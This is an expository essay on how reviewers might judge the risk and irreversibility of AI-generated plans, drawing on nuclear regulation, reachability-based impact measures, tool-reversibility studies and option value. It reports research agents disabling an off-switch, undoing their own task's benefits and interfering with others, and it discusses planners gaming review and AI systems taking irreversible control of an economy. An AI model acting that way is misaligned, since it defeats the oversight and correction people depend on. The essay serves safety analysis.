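These figures apply to a single reactor, so they can make the risk from many reactors seem smaller than it is. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, we would expect about one core damage accident per century among them. Similarly, a risk that seems tiny for one AI-generated plan could be serious if people approve a million such plans.

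The bottom row of the table resembles a veto threshold, a level of one variable at which a reviewer rejects or escalates a plan whatever its other merits. But the NRC deliberately left the boundaries blurred, because no risk assessment is precise enough to show with certainty which side of a line a change falls on. It treats the numbers as indicative, examines an application more closely as the results approach a boundary, and allows an owner to argue that the calculation has missed some benefit. The agency is stricter when owners approve their own changes. An owner whose results exceed the numbers can't treat the guidelines as met, but may send the case to the agency instead.

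The guide also covers two ways a dangerous proposal can look acceptable, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. One is for an owner to split a large change into small ones. Ten changes that each added 0.9 in a million would all fall in the top row, but together they would add 9 in a million. The agency therefore expects reviewers to track the cumulative effect.

An owner could also combine several changes so that an improvement hides an increase in risk. The NRC expects owners not to raise the risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in exchange for lowering the risk from unlikely ones, such as an earthquake. A combined change should also not create a significant new route to an accident. A planner that bundles thousands of steps has many more chances to make such trades, so a reviewer would need to see where risk rose as well as the net result.

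### The principles that go with the numbers

The numerical limits help with only one of five principles that the NRC applies to a proposed change. The change should

- comply with current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption
- be consistent with defence in depth
- keep sufficient safety margins
- cause only a small increase in risk, if any
- come with a way to monitor its effects.

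Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that people are still safe if one fails. At a nuclear plant, a sturdy design makes accidents less likely, and other systems keep an accident from damaging the core. Containment holds in the radioactive material if the core melts, and people nearby can shelter or evacuate if some escapes. A change to the plant should keep a reasonable balance among these layers.

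The agency prefers equipment to procedures. An owner can sometimes make up for weaker equipment with more inspections or instructions to staff, but has to show that the plant won't depend too much on these measures. The same concern applies to a plan that gives an AI agent access to a city's water valves and relies on a tired operator to notice mistakes. A physical limit on how far each valve can close would protect the city even if the operator fell asleep.

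The main argument for defence in depth is that a risk assessment can leave things out. The NRC distinguishes uncertainty about particular numbers, such as how often a pump fails, from uncertainty about whether the model is right and whether it is complete. Engineers can handle uncertain numbers by calculating the result over a range of values, and they can test a model by changing its assumptions. Missing items are much harder to handle, because nobody has estimated how large they are. For example, the NRC accepts that engineers can't yet calculate how much a plant's risk depends on the way people run it.

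This problem is likely to be worse for AI-generated plans. American engineers have studied one main type of reactor for decades and have records of accidents, near misses and broken parts, but a plan reviewer may face a combination of actions that nobody has tried. In that case, a very low estimate of deaths is weak evidence of safety, particularly if the planner made the estimate, and independent layers of protection matter more.

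Monitoring gives people another chance to catch a mistake. The agency's staff want to know that the measurements track the risk, and that an owner would notice a problem long before it threatened public health. A reviewer of an AI plan could approve only the early steps and require certain readings before the agents continued.

People who want to modernise nuclear regulation also accept that risk figures aren't enough by themselves. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance advocates for new reactors, and its *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) argues that overall measures of risk can contribute to a finding that a reactor is safe. But the group says regulators would still need limits on radiation doses to workers and the public, and on what a plant releases into the environment.

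### What the surrogates miss

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Core damage frequency describes one reactor at a time, so it doesn't show how likely several reactors are to fail together. Suppose two reactors on the same site each have a core damage frequency of 10 in a million per year. If their accidents are independent, both will melt down in the same year about once in 10 billion years. But if half of each reactor's risk comes from a flood that would wreck them both, this will happen about once in 200,000 years, or 50,000 times as often, even though each reactor's core damage frequency is the same.

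Core damage frequency also excludes accidents involving used fuel. Plants keep this fuel in pools of water outside the core, where it can overheat and burn if the water drains away, even while the fuel in the reactor is safe.

A reviewer also learns little about damage to land from these surrogates. More than 150,000 people left their homes because of the Fukushima accident. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness, but the Japanese authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths in the prefecture to the evacuation and the hardship that followed. If radioactive material escapes after everyone has left, the accident may not count as a large early release. Core damage frequency would include it, but would give the same weight to an accident confined to the containment building and one that made a town uninhabitable.

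Another gap in the health goals is that they limit each individual's risk but not the total number of deaths. If each neighbour has a 1-in-2-million chance per year of dying because of a plant, a plant with 1,000 neighbours would cause an average of 0.0005 deaths per year, and one with a million neighbours would cause 0.5. Yet both plants could meet the same goal. A limit on individual risk is fair to each person, but a plan reviewer worried about catastrophe also needs to know how many people would be in danger at once.

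### What regulators changed after Fukushima

In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing both their power and their normal source of cooling water. They needed portable equipment and a strategy to protect every reactor on a site at once, as well as better water-level gauges in used-fuel pools. The agency made the main requirements permanent in 2019. Much of this was defence in depth, because a portable pump can help after a flood, a fire or an event that nobody included in the risk assessment.

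Regulators did less about land. In 2013 the Commission kept its existing approach, which counts property damage in cost-benefit analyses, and told its staff to update the guidance. In the 2018 version of Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC explained defence in depth in much more detail but kept core damage and large early release as the main measures. Owners still calculate both for each reactor separately.

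The agency has since allowed other measures in its rules for new reactors. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, describes Part 53, a voluntary licensing route that the agency approved in March 2026. Risk assessments have a larger role under Part 53 than before, and should cover accidents that affect several reactor modules as well as risks from new fuels and coolants. Applicants propose their own overall risk measures and the levels they intend to meet. This makes sense for reactors without a conventional core to damage, but the reviewer then has to judge the measure as well as the result. A plan reviewer would face the same difficulty if the planner could choose its own summary variables.

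Reactor owners may already make some changes without asking permission, if the changes don't increase certain risks by more than a minimal amount. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which the agency proposed in July 2026, would let them use calculated risk figures to show this. It would also allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it, so the decision would take into account how many people live nearby. In October 2026, ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* described a different rule as the first major reactor change the agency had finalised under the same executive order, so the July proposal was apparently still pending.

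Reviewers could save a lot of work by using risk figures to decide which proposals need review. But this would be dangerous for AI-generated plans if the planner supplied the figures, because a plan whose risk was underestimated would skip the review that might have caught the error.

### Deaths as a summary variable

Reviewers should track deaths because deaths matter whatever causes them. A death count can include deaths from a pandemic, a war, a failed dam or the closure of a cancer clinic, and the reviewer doesn't need to know in advance which of these the plan would cause. Reviewers who track deaths can also approve most useful plans, as long as they tolerate small risks.

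Deaths may not occur until years after a plan takes effect. If AI systems took over an economy and later stopped maintaining it, as in the objection to davidad's boundaries, fewer people than usual might die in the first few years. A perfect forecast would include the later deaths, but the forecaster would have to predict what the systems would do once nobody could stop them. It is much easier to predict that the systems will control the water, power and food supplies, because that is written in the plan.

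Nuclear engineers can track an earlier event, core damage, because the fuel in a reactor has to fail before much of its radioactive material can escape. AI-generated plans have no single equivalent, but many of them could cause a catastrophe only after someone gained access to something dangerous, people lost the ability to intervene, or a change became impossible to undo. A reviewer can look for each of these before anyone dies.

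A death count would miss some catastrophes entirely. Suppose the AI systems keep the economy running forever, and nobody can switch them off, replace them or reverse their decisions. Everyone has food, medicine and a home, and lives longer than they would have without the plan. The plan causes no extra deaths over any time horizon, but people have permanently lost the chance to choose a different future.

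## How can a reviewer measure irreversibility?

To look for permanent losses, such as the loss of control over an automated economy, a reviewer can ask whether, and how quickly, someone can still get from one state of the world to another. This property is called reachability, and several impact measures are based on it. An impact measure is a formula for how much an agent's action changes the world, or changes what can still be achieved in it, relative to a baseline.

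### Getting back to the start

The simplest test is whether the starting state is still reachable. Let N be the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ, over all available policies,

where γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that sets how much delay matters. If nobody can ever get to y, R is zero. If γ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and R is the probability of getting there eventually.

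Suppose a plan involves cutting down a forest that would take 50 years to regrow. With γ at 0.95 per year, the reachability of the original forest is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. With γ at 1, the reachability is 1, the same as if the forest had never been cut down. A reviewer who considers 50 years without the forest a serious loss therefore needs a γ below 1.

The penalty in this test is 1 − R(state after the plan; starting state). It fails to distinguish a broken vase from a burnt house. Nobody can restore either exactly, so both get the maximum penalty of 1. An agent that has broken one vase also has no reason to avoid breaking a hundred more, because its penalty can't rise any further.

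Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a finer measure. Relative reachability takes account of every state the world could be in, and averages the reachability that has been lost:

penalty = (1 ÷ number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(plan; s), 0).

The sum runs over all states s. R(baseline; s) is the reachability of s from the baseline, and R(plan; s) is its reachability after the plan.

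Suppose a house has ten possible states, each of which is either reachable or not. Eight are reachable in the baseline. The vase is intact in three of these, it is broken but the house is standing in four, and the house is a ruin in one. In the other two states, a tree that fell last winter is still standing, so nobody can reach them.

| Event | States still reachable | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability penalty |
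|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The vase breaks | 5 | 1 | (8 − 5) ÷ 10 = 0.3 |
| The house burns down | 1 | 1 | (8 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.7 |

Like davidad's features, the formula doesn't count gains. If a plan broke the vase but made the two remaining states reachable, its penalty would still be 0.3.

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind tested relative reachability in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a box blocks an agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route leaves the box where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so an agent with the simpler penalty took the shorter one. An agent with relative reachability took the longer one. On a scale from 0 for the unsafe behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, the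 simpler penalty scored 0 with every baseline, and relative reachability scored close to 1.

### Which states count

The penalty depends on how the reviewer divides the world into states. Suppose the reviewer describes the position of the vase more precisely, so that the three states with an intact vase become 30. There are now 37 states, of which 35 are reachable in the baseline. Breaking the vase makes 30 of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.81, and burning the house down makes 34 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.92. Breaking the vase now seems almost as serious as burning the house down, although only the description has changed.

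Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, since people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. The 30 detailed states could then share the weight of the original three. But someone has to choose the weights, and impact measures were supposed to reduce the need to specify what people value.

Such a choice is hard to avoid. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) discusses an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If a reviewer measured impact by how much mass had moved, killing every human would count as a tiny impact by comparison. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives a more ordinary example, an AI running a chemical plant. If the AI is penalised for the mass of its waste, it may choose a reaction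 that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen.

Some irreversible changes are good or necessary, so a reviewer who vetoed every irreversible step would reject some useful plans. Eradicating a disease makes every state in which people still catch it much harder to reach, and an unweighted measure would count that as a loss. Krakovna and colleagues would handle necessary damage, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, by weighing the penalty against the reward for the task.

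The full calculation is also impossible for a real plan, because even a world described by only 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states. Krakovna and colleagues propose using representative states instead. A reviewer might choose 30 states that people care about, such as "the river is safe to drink from" or "the city can run its own power grid", and estimate how reachable each would be with and without the plan.

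### Interference and offsetting

A reviewer also has to choose a baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues compared three. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did up to the last step and then done nothing.

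The starting-state baseline can lead to interference, in which an agent prevents changes that other people make. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. The agent only has to reach a goal, and disturbing the sushi doesn't help it get there faster. Once the diner eats, every state that includes the sushi becomes unreachable. An agent with a relative reachability penalty therefore took the dish off the belt and scored 0, which was worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty.

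With the inaction baseline, the diner eats the sushi whether or not the agent acts, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can lead to offsetting, in which an agent undoes the benefits of its own task. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back.

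The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Each action counts once, when the agent takes it, so putting the vase back earns the agent nothing.

| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a diner | Vase about to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the sushi away | Agent saves the vase |
| Inaction | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase, then may put it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase |

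The table shows the results for relative reachability. With the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt when the measure penalised delay. It did not put the vase back when γ was 1 (no penalty for delay) and the measure counted only losses. The agent could still return the vase to the belt at any time, so it had lost nothing.

A planner that revises its proposals until one passes review has similar incentives. Suppose a city asks for enough water to last until September, and the reservoir would run dry if nobody acted. A plan that supplies the water and then drains the reservoir in October ends up closer to the inaction baseline than one that leaves it full.

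The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, a baseline that starts from the previous step includes the broken vase, so the agent is never penalised. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing more, once with its latest action and once without it, and compare the two futures.

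These tests show that a badly chosen baseline can cause harm, but they are weak evidence that a well-chosen one would be safe outside a gridworld. Unlike a plan reviewer, the researchers had a perfect simulator of what would happen if the agent did nothing, and a score that captured what the designers really wanted. They tried eight strengths for each penalty and kept the one that scored best.

Relative reachability also failed an off-switch test. With the inaction baseline, an agent penalised only for lost reachability disabled the switch so that it could finish its task. The penalty didn't prevent this because an agent that stays on can reach more states than one that has been turned off, and this version of the measure ignores gains. Penalising gains as well stopped the behaviour, but would also discourage useful changes. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a measure of lost reachability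 to protect human control.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. Lindner and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues noticed that a car on a winding road would not be penalised for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway.

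The same thing could happen in plan review if an AI system already runs a city's pumps. If "doing nothing" means the pumps stop, almost any plan will look good by comparison. A fairer baseline would have the current operators carry on as usual. Lindner and colleagues agree that experts can sometimes design a safe baseline like this, but warn that it takes time and isn't always possible.

They also point out that offsetting is sometimes what people want. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot should close the door behind it. But the stepwise baseline penalises it for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. Offsetting is desirable here because opening the door was only a means of doing the task, whereas saving the vase from the conveyor belt was the point of the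 task. Lindner and colleagues suggest drawing a graph of causes and effects, and protecting whatever follows from the goal. They leave open what to do about tasks with no clear end.

A reviewer can apply this distinction to a plan's cleanup steps. Removing a temporary dam after repairs are finished is good practice, but draining the reservoir that the repairs were supposed to fill is not.

Small actions can also have large, unpredictable effects. A robot may change next year's weather just by moving around, so comparing two simulated futures would show an enormous difference whatever the robot did. Lindner and colleagues favour an earlier proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare probabilities instead. If a hurricane strikes in 3 per cent of simulated runs with the plan and 3 per cent without it, the plan hasn't made a hurricane more likely, even if the storms come on different days.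 As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had built an impact measure this way.

Designers also have to decide how heavily to weigh the penalty against the reward. They often start with a heavy penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful, but the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something unsafe. Lindner and colleagues mention treating a high penalty as a signal to ask a person instead. This approach suits plan review, and the reviewer doesn't need to set a rate for trading damage against profit.

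### Sorting actions by whether someone can undo them

By 2026 researchers were applying these ideas to AI agents that use software tools to edit files, send messages and book flights. Nobody can list every state of the internet, so the researchers mostly classified actions rather than states.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. An idempotent action, in the paper's sense of the term, changes nothing outside the agent; reading a file is an example. A reversible action, such as creating a file that the agent can later delete, has an exact inverse. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but someone can make up for it at a cost, such as the fee for cancelling a ticket. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, has no acceptable remedy.

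They argue that once an agent has taken a compensable or irreversible action, even a cleverer planner can't avoid the losses from changing course. The way to reduce those losses is to provide better tools, such as a cancellation function, or to leave the irreversible steps until last. A plan reviewer can often do the latter by sending a plan back with its steps reordered.

They also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

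ratio = number of idempotent or reversible tools ÷ number of tools available.

The fraction of an agent's tools that are harmless is easy to calculate in advance, but it doesn't reflect how often the agent uses each tool. If an agent has nine harmless tools and one that sends payments, the fraction is 0.9 whether the agent makes one payment or a thousand.

In 1,008 simulated runs, Zhai and colleagues had an AI agent carry out tasks such as planning an event, and changed the instructions partway through. One method undid the agent's work only as far back as the first action that conflicted with the new instructions. It threw away an average of 0.78 actions per run, compared with 11.41 for starting again. An AI judge gave the two methods similar marks, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5. An agent that had the new instructions from the start scored 3.79, so undoing work didn't fully make up for having started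 with the old instructions.

### Searching for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a gate that looks for a way to reverse an action before an agent takes it. For each tool that changes something, people write down in advance what would undo it and how confident they are, as a weight w between 0 and 1. The gate then searches these rules for a sequence of reversing steps and gives each step a score:

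- an exact inverse scores w
- an inverse that works only under some condition scores w if the condition currently holds, and 0 otherwise
- a compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects costs such as a cancellation fee
- an action that uses something up for good, or has effects outside the system, scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step. The gate blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. Suppose w is 0.9 for a booking that the agent could cancel. A loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.81, so the booking goes ahead, but a loss of 0.2 gives a score of 0.72, so the gate blocks it.

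Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The gate raised four of the six models' scores on airline tasks by 0.11 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it lowered most models' scores on shop tasks, in one case from 0.46 to 0.21. The actions it blocked there included returns and exchanges, which customers may have been entitled to request.

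One comparison casts doubt on whether the search caused the gains. The airline rules contained no exact inverses, so when the researchers allowed only those, the gate blocked almost every action that changed anything. The score still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent may simply do better when something stops it from acting. Kang and colleagues accept this possibility and add that a higher task score doesn't show that the gate prevented any harm.

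The gate also never runs the reversing steps. A sequence that looks valid under the rules might fail in practice, so a reviewer should check that it works.

### Declared classes

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed that each tool should come with a declared reversibility class.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on anything outside | Act freely |
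| R1 | The agent can restore the previous state exactly | Act, then tell someone |
| R2 | A further action can make up for it at a limited, known cost | Ask first, or use a budget agreed in advance |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo it or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

An action qualifies for R1 only if there is a full record of the previous state, the agent already has the authority to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An unclassified tool counts as R4.

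Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools, putting 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. Sufi then reviewed a sample, also with AI help, and gave 148 ratings. Of these, 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat this comparison as a measure of accuracy, because Sufi wasn't an independent reviewer, but it suggests that the classes leave plenty of room for judgement.

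Definitions of reversibility classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues consider a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put a message to outsiders in R4. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) also puts email among the actions nobody can take back. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but the recipients have read it by the time anyone tries to undo it. A reviewer who sees the label "reversible" therefore needs to know which definition was used.

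Kovalenko and Redchych also found that labels may not change what an agent does. They trained small models to ask before taking such actions. The models learned to ask when using the tools from their training, but asked less reliably with new tools, partly because they had learned to associate asking with particular tool names.

### How many actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covered 998,481 actions that AI agents took through its public API. Only 0.8 per cent of these actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way.

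A low percentage can still mean many irreversible actions in a long plan. At the same rate, a plan with 4,000 steps would contain about 32. The rate in another plan could be very different, because nearly half of the actions in the sample came from software engineering, where agents repeatedly read and edit files.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the labelling. The company checked the labels against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its researchers couldn't inspect the records by hand. Some of the actions may have been simulated. Most importantly for a plan reviewer, the study assessed each action separately, so it couldn't measure the combined effect of a series of actions.

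### What the labels miss

Nobody can take back information once it has got out. An agent can delete a public post, but its readers will still know what it said. If a plan involves publishing instructions for making a pathogen, the relevant state of the world is people's knowledge, and restoring the web page doesn't change that.

A leak can also come from two steps that look safe separately. For example, an agent can read a patient's file, which changes nothing, and then put the file's contents into the address of a web page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi therefore built a guard that keeps track of the session. After an agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

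A replay of 2,158 recorded runs tested when the guard would have asked for approval. The action responsible could be identified in 29 successful attacks. The guard would have stopped all 29, while a simpler rule that distinguished only between reading and writing would have stopped 18. The guard would have added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. It would have stopped the 11 extra attacks because it treated web visits as a possible leak, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of attack.

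Steps that are each reversible on their own can be irreversible together. Suppose a hospital keeps two copies of its records. Deleting either copy alone is reversible, because someone can restore it from the other. A plan that deletes both destroys the records, but a reviewer who checked each deletion against the state before the plan began would label both reversible. To label a step correctly, the reviewer has to take account of every step before it.

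POLAR scores a sequence by its weakest step, which can hide a similar problem. If each of ten reversing steps scores 0.81, the sequence also scores 0.81 and passes. But if those scores were independent chances of success, all ten steps would work only 12 per cent of the time.

Undoing a step can also become more harmful as time passes. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change may do severe damage because people have since made decisions that depend on it. Waghmare and Sufi saw this on a small scale. When they restored a saved copy of a file after an agent's edit, they erased a paragraph that someone else had added in the meantime. A method that compared the versions kept the new paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

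### Checking the way back for a whole plan

A reviewer can catch many of these problems by measuring reachability at several points in the plan. Comparing the finished plan with inaction shows the total loss, including losses that build up over many small steps. The reviewer can also compare each stage with stopping just before it to find where the loss happens. In the hospital example, this second comparison would identify the deletion of the last copy, and the reviewer could ask the planner to drop or delay that step.

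For this comparison, the simulation shouldn't always assume that the agent stops after the step in question. Suppose a plan disconnects an old water main on Monday and connects a new one on Tuesday. If the simulation stops on Monday, the city has no water and the step looks disastrous. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent would do next. A plan reviewer should probably run both versions, because the one that stops on Monday shows what would happen if the plan were interrupted that night.

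The reviewer also needs evidence that the recovery method works. Waghmare and Sufi found that a standard command for undoing a change in Git, a system that records versions of files, usually restored everything they checked. But if the agent was in the middle of merging two versions, the command lost the record of the merge. A planner could be required to rehearse this kind of recovery on a copy of the system before starting the real work. The reviewer should also ask how long recovery will remain possible. If a backup lasts for 30 days and the first inspection is on day 60, the backup will be gone before the inspection can find a mistake.

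Finally, the reviewer has to ask who could carry out the recovery. Krakovna and colleagues define reachability by what the agent can do, because they want to influence the agent's behaviour. If only the planner's agents know how to restart an old water plant, the plant would count as recoverable under this definition, but the people of the city could recover it only if the agents agreed to help.

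## What does option value add to irreversibility?

A reviewer who knows that a plan is irreversible still has to decide whether and when to approve it. Reachability measures show what the plan would rule out, but not whether people will soon know enough to make a better decision. The decision depends on option value, the value of keeping a choice open while people learn more, which economists have a way to calculate.

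### Why comparing averages approves too much

The calculation goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to work Claude Henry published the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model as a choice about a piece of land. The owner can develop the land now, or preserve it and decide later whether to develop it, when they will know how much each use is worth. They can't restore the land once they have developed it.

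Analysts often replace the unknown future benefits with their average and then choose. Fisher says he has done this himself. The shortcut makes the owner decide today on the average, when they could decide later on the facts. If B is the net benefit of developing the land later, then

E[max(B, 0)] ≥ max(E[B], 0).

The left side is what an owner can expect if they learn B before deciding, and the right side is what they can expect if they decide on the average. The left side is never smaller, because an owner who learns B is free to ignore it, and it is larger whenever learning B could change the decision.

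Suppose a planner proposes releasing an engineered microbe that eats plastic in the sea. There is a 60 per cent chance that it works, for a benefit of 100, and a 40 per cent chance that it harms marine life, for a loss of 120. Nobody could remove it once it was released. Waiting a year would mean a loss of 10, because more plastic would build up, but a study in sealed tanks during that year would show whether the microbe works or does harm.

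| Decision | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the plan for good | | 0 |
| Approve now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
| Wait a year without the study, then approve | 12 − 10 | 2 |
| Wait for the study, then approve only if the microbe is safe | 0.6 × 100 − 10 | 50 |

A reviewer who compared expected benefits of 60 with expected costs of 48 would approve now and give up an expected 38 by doing so.

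Two different numbers describe the advantage of waiting. The quasi-option value, which measures what learning is worth if the reviewer waits, is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, or 50 − 2 = 48. The option value that Dixit and Pindyck developed for business investments is the net gain of waiting over acting when the reviewer can learn, or 50 − 12 = 38. Fisher argued that the two were equivalent, but Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, reports that other economists later showed them to be different.

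The 48 is also the loss that the study lets the reviewer avoid (0.4 × 120), and the largest loss from delay that the reviewer should accept. If the delay caused a loss of 48, waiting would be worth 12, the same as approving now.

A reviewer who postponed every plan with a positive quasi-option value would postpone far too many, because that value is never negative. In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Acting now has an expected value of 1. Waiting to learn the payoff lets the owner avoid paying for a failure, which raises the expected value to 1.5 before discounting for delay. But if the owner values next period's benefits at less than two-thirds of today's, they should act now, even though learning would still have some value.

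### What the result depends on

OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for a quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. The microbe plan meets all three, and the numbers change quickly when one of them weakens.

If the tank study gives the right answer only 80 per cent of the time, waiting for it is worth 28.4, still more than the 12 from approving now. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 6.8, and the reviewer should approve now or find a better study. A reviewer therefore has to ask what people would do with the extra time. The third row of the table shows a delay in which nobody investigates anything.

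If someone could remove the microbe after a year, limiting the loss to 20, approving now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, slightly more than waiting. When people can undo a plan with little loss, trying it may be the best way to learn about it.

The original model also assumes an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the model's conclusions need changing when the owner can develop part of the land. This matters for plan review because reviewers can often approve a pilot. Suppose a plan to replace ten pumping stations has the same payoffs as the microbe, and the only way to learn whether it will bring the benefit or the loss is to replace one station. If the pilot carries a tenth of the benefit or loss, and delaying the other nine stations costs 9, the pilot is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 12 − 9 = 46.2, much more than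 replacing all ten at once. A pilot release wouldn't limit the loss in this way for a microbe that spreads.

Economists have also found exceptions to the preference for flexibility. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the preference fails if people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

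### Keeping later tasks possible

These calculations need a list of outcomes with probabilities, but a reviewer often can't say what people will learn or what they will then want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that needs less information. It rewards an agent for leaving the world in a state from which the agent could still do other tasks.

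In their version, a later task is to reach some particular state, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. An agent that has finished its current task receives

bonus = β × average of γᴺ over all possible later tasks,

where N is the number of steps the later task would take, γ discounts for delay as it does in reachability, and β sets how much later tasks matter compared with the current one. If the agent has broken a vase, it can't put flowers in it, so that task adds nothing to the bonus.

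An agent with only this bonus would take the diner's sushi, for the same reason as with the starting-state baseline. The researchers therefore added a baseline policy, which is a default course of action such as doing nothing. They imagine a second agent that follows the default and then attempts the same later task. The bonus counts whichever agent is slower:

γ^max(N, N′),

where N′ is the number of steps for the second agent. If the diner would have eaten the food anyway, the second agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the first agent gains nothing by taking it. It also gains nothing by making a task quicker than it would have been by default.

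Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. Three contained the sushi, a vase or a box. In the other two, the agent had to collect coins and could get boxes stuck by pushing them out of its way. The table gives the average number of unwanted effects per run.

| Method | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
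| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The second method failed in the coin worlds because coins disappear when the agent collects them, which makes it impossible to return to the starting state. The agent would lose its bonus for returning whatever it did with the boxes, so it had no reason to be careful with them. The future-tasks agent went around the boxes.

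The last row matters most for plan review because its result relies on an estimate, as a reviewer of a real plan would have to. The exact calculation was too large for a world with three boxes and three coins, so the researchers trained a small neural network to estimate it. Using the estimate reduced the unwanted effects from three to about one, but the estimates got worse as the worlds became more complicated.

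Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to choose the baseline policy, but they recommend running it from the start of the task to avoid the open-door problem with the stepwise baseline. This brings back the risk of offsetting, which they suggest preventing by rewarding the agent for every state in which the task is complete, rather than for the act of completing it. For the city's reservoir, that would mean judging a plan by whether there is water in every month from September on.

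*Anticipatory Planning* (2023) uses a related idea with a known set of later tasks. In one example, a robot has to clear a space for a block. A planner that considers only the present task moves the obstacle onto the spot where the next block has to go. A planner that estimates the effort later tasks will take puts the obstacle somewhere harmless, which takes a little more effort at first. A city that knows it will need to repair its pumps every year could give that task a high weight instead of treating all possible states alike.

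### How to count options

Giving every later task the same weight is a way of counting options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed what leads to such counting. They began with three plausible rules for comparing how much freedom people have:

- two people with one option each have equal freedom, whatever the options are
- having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them
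- adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which set gives more freedom.

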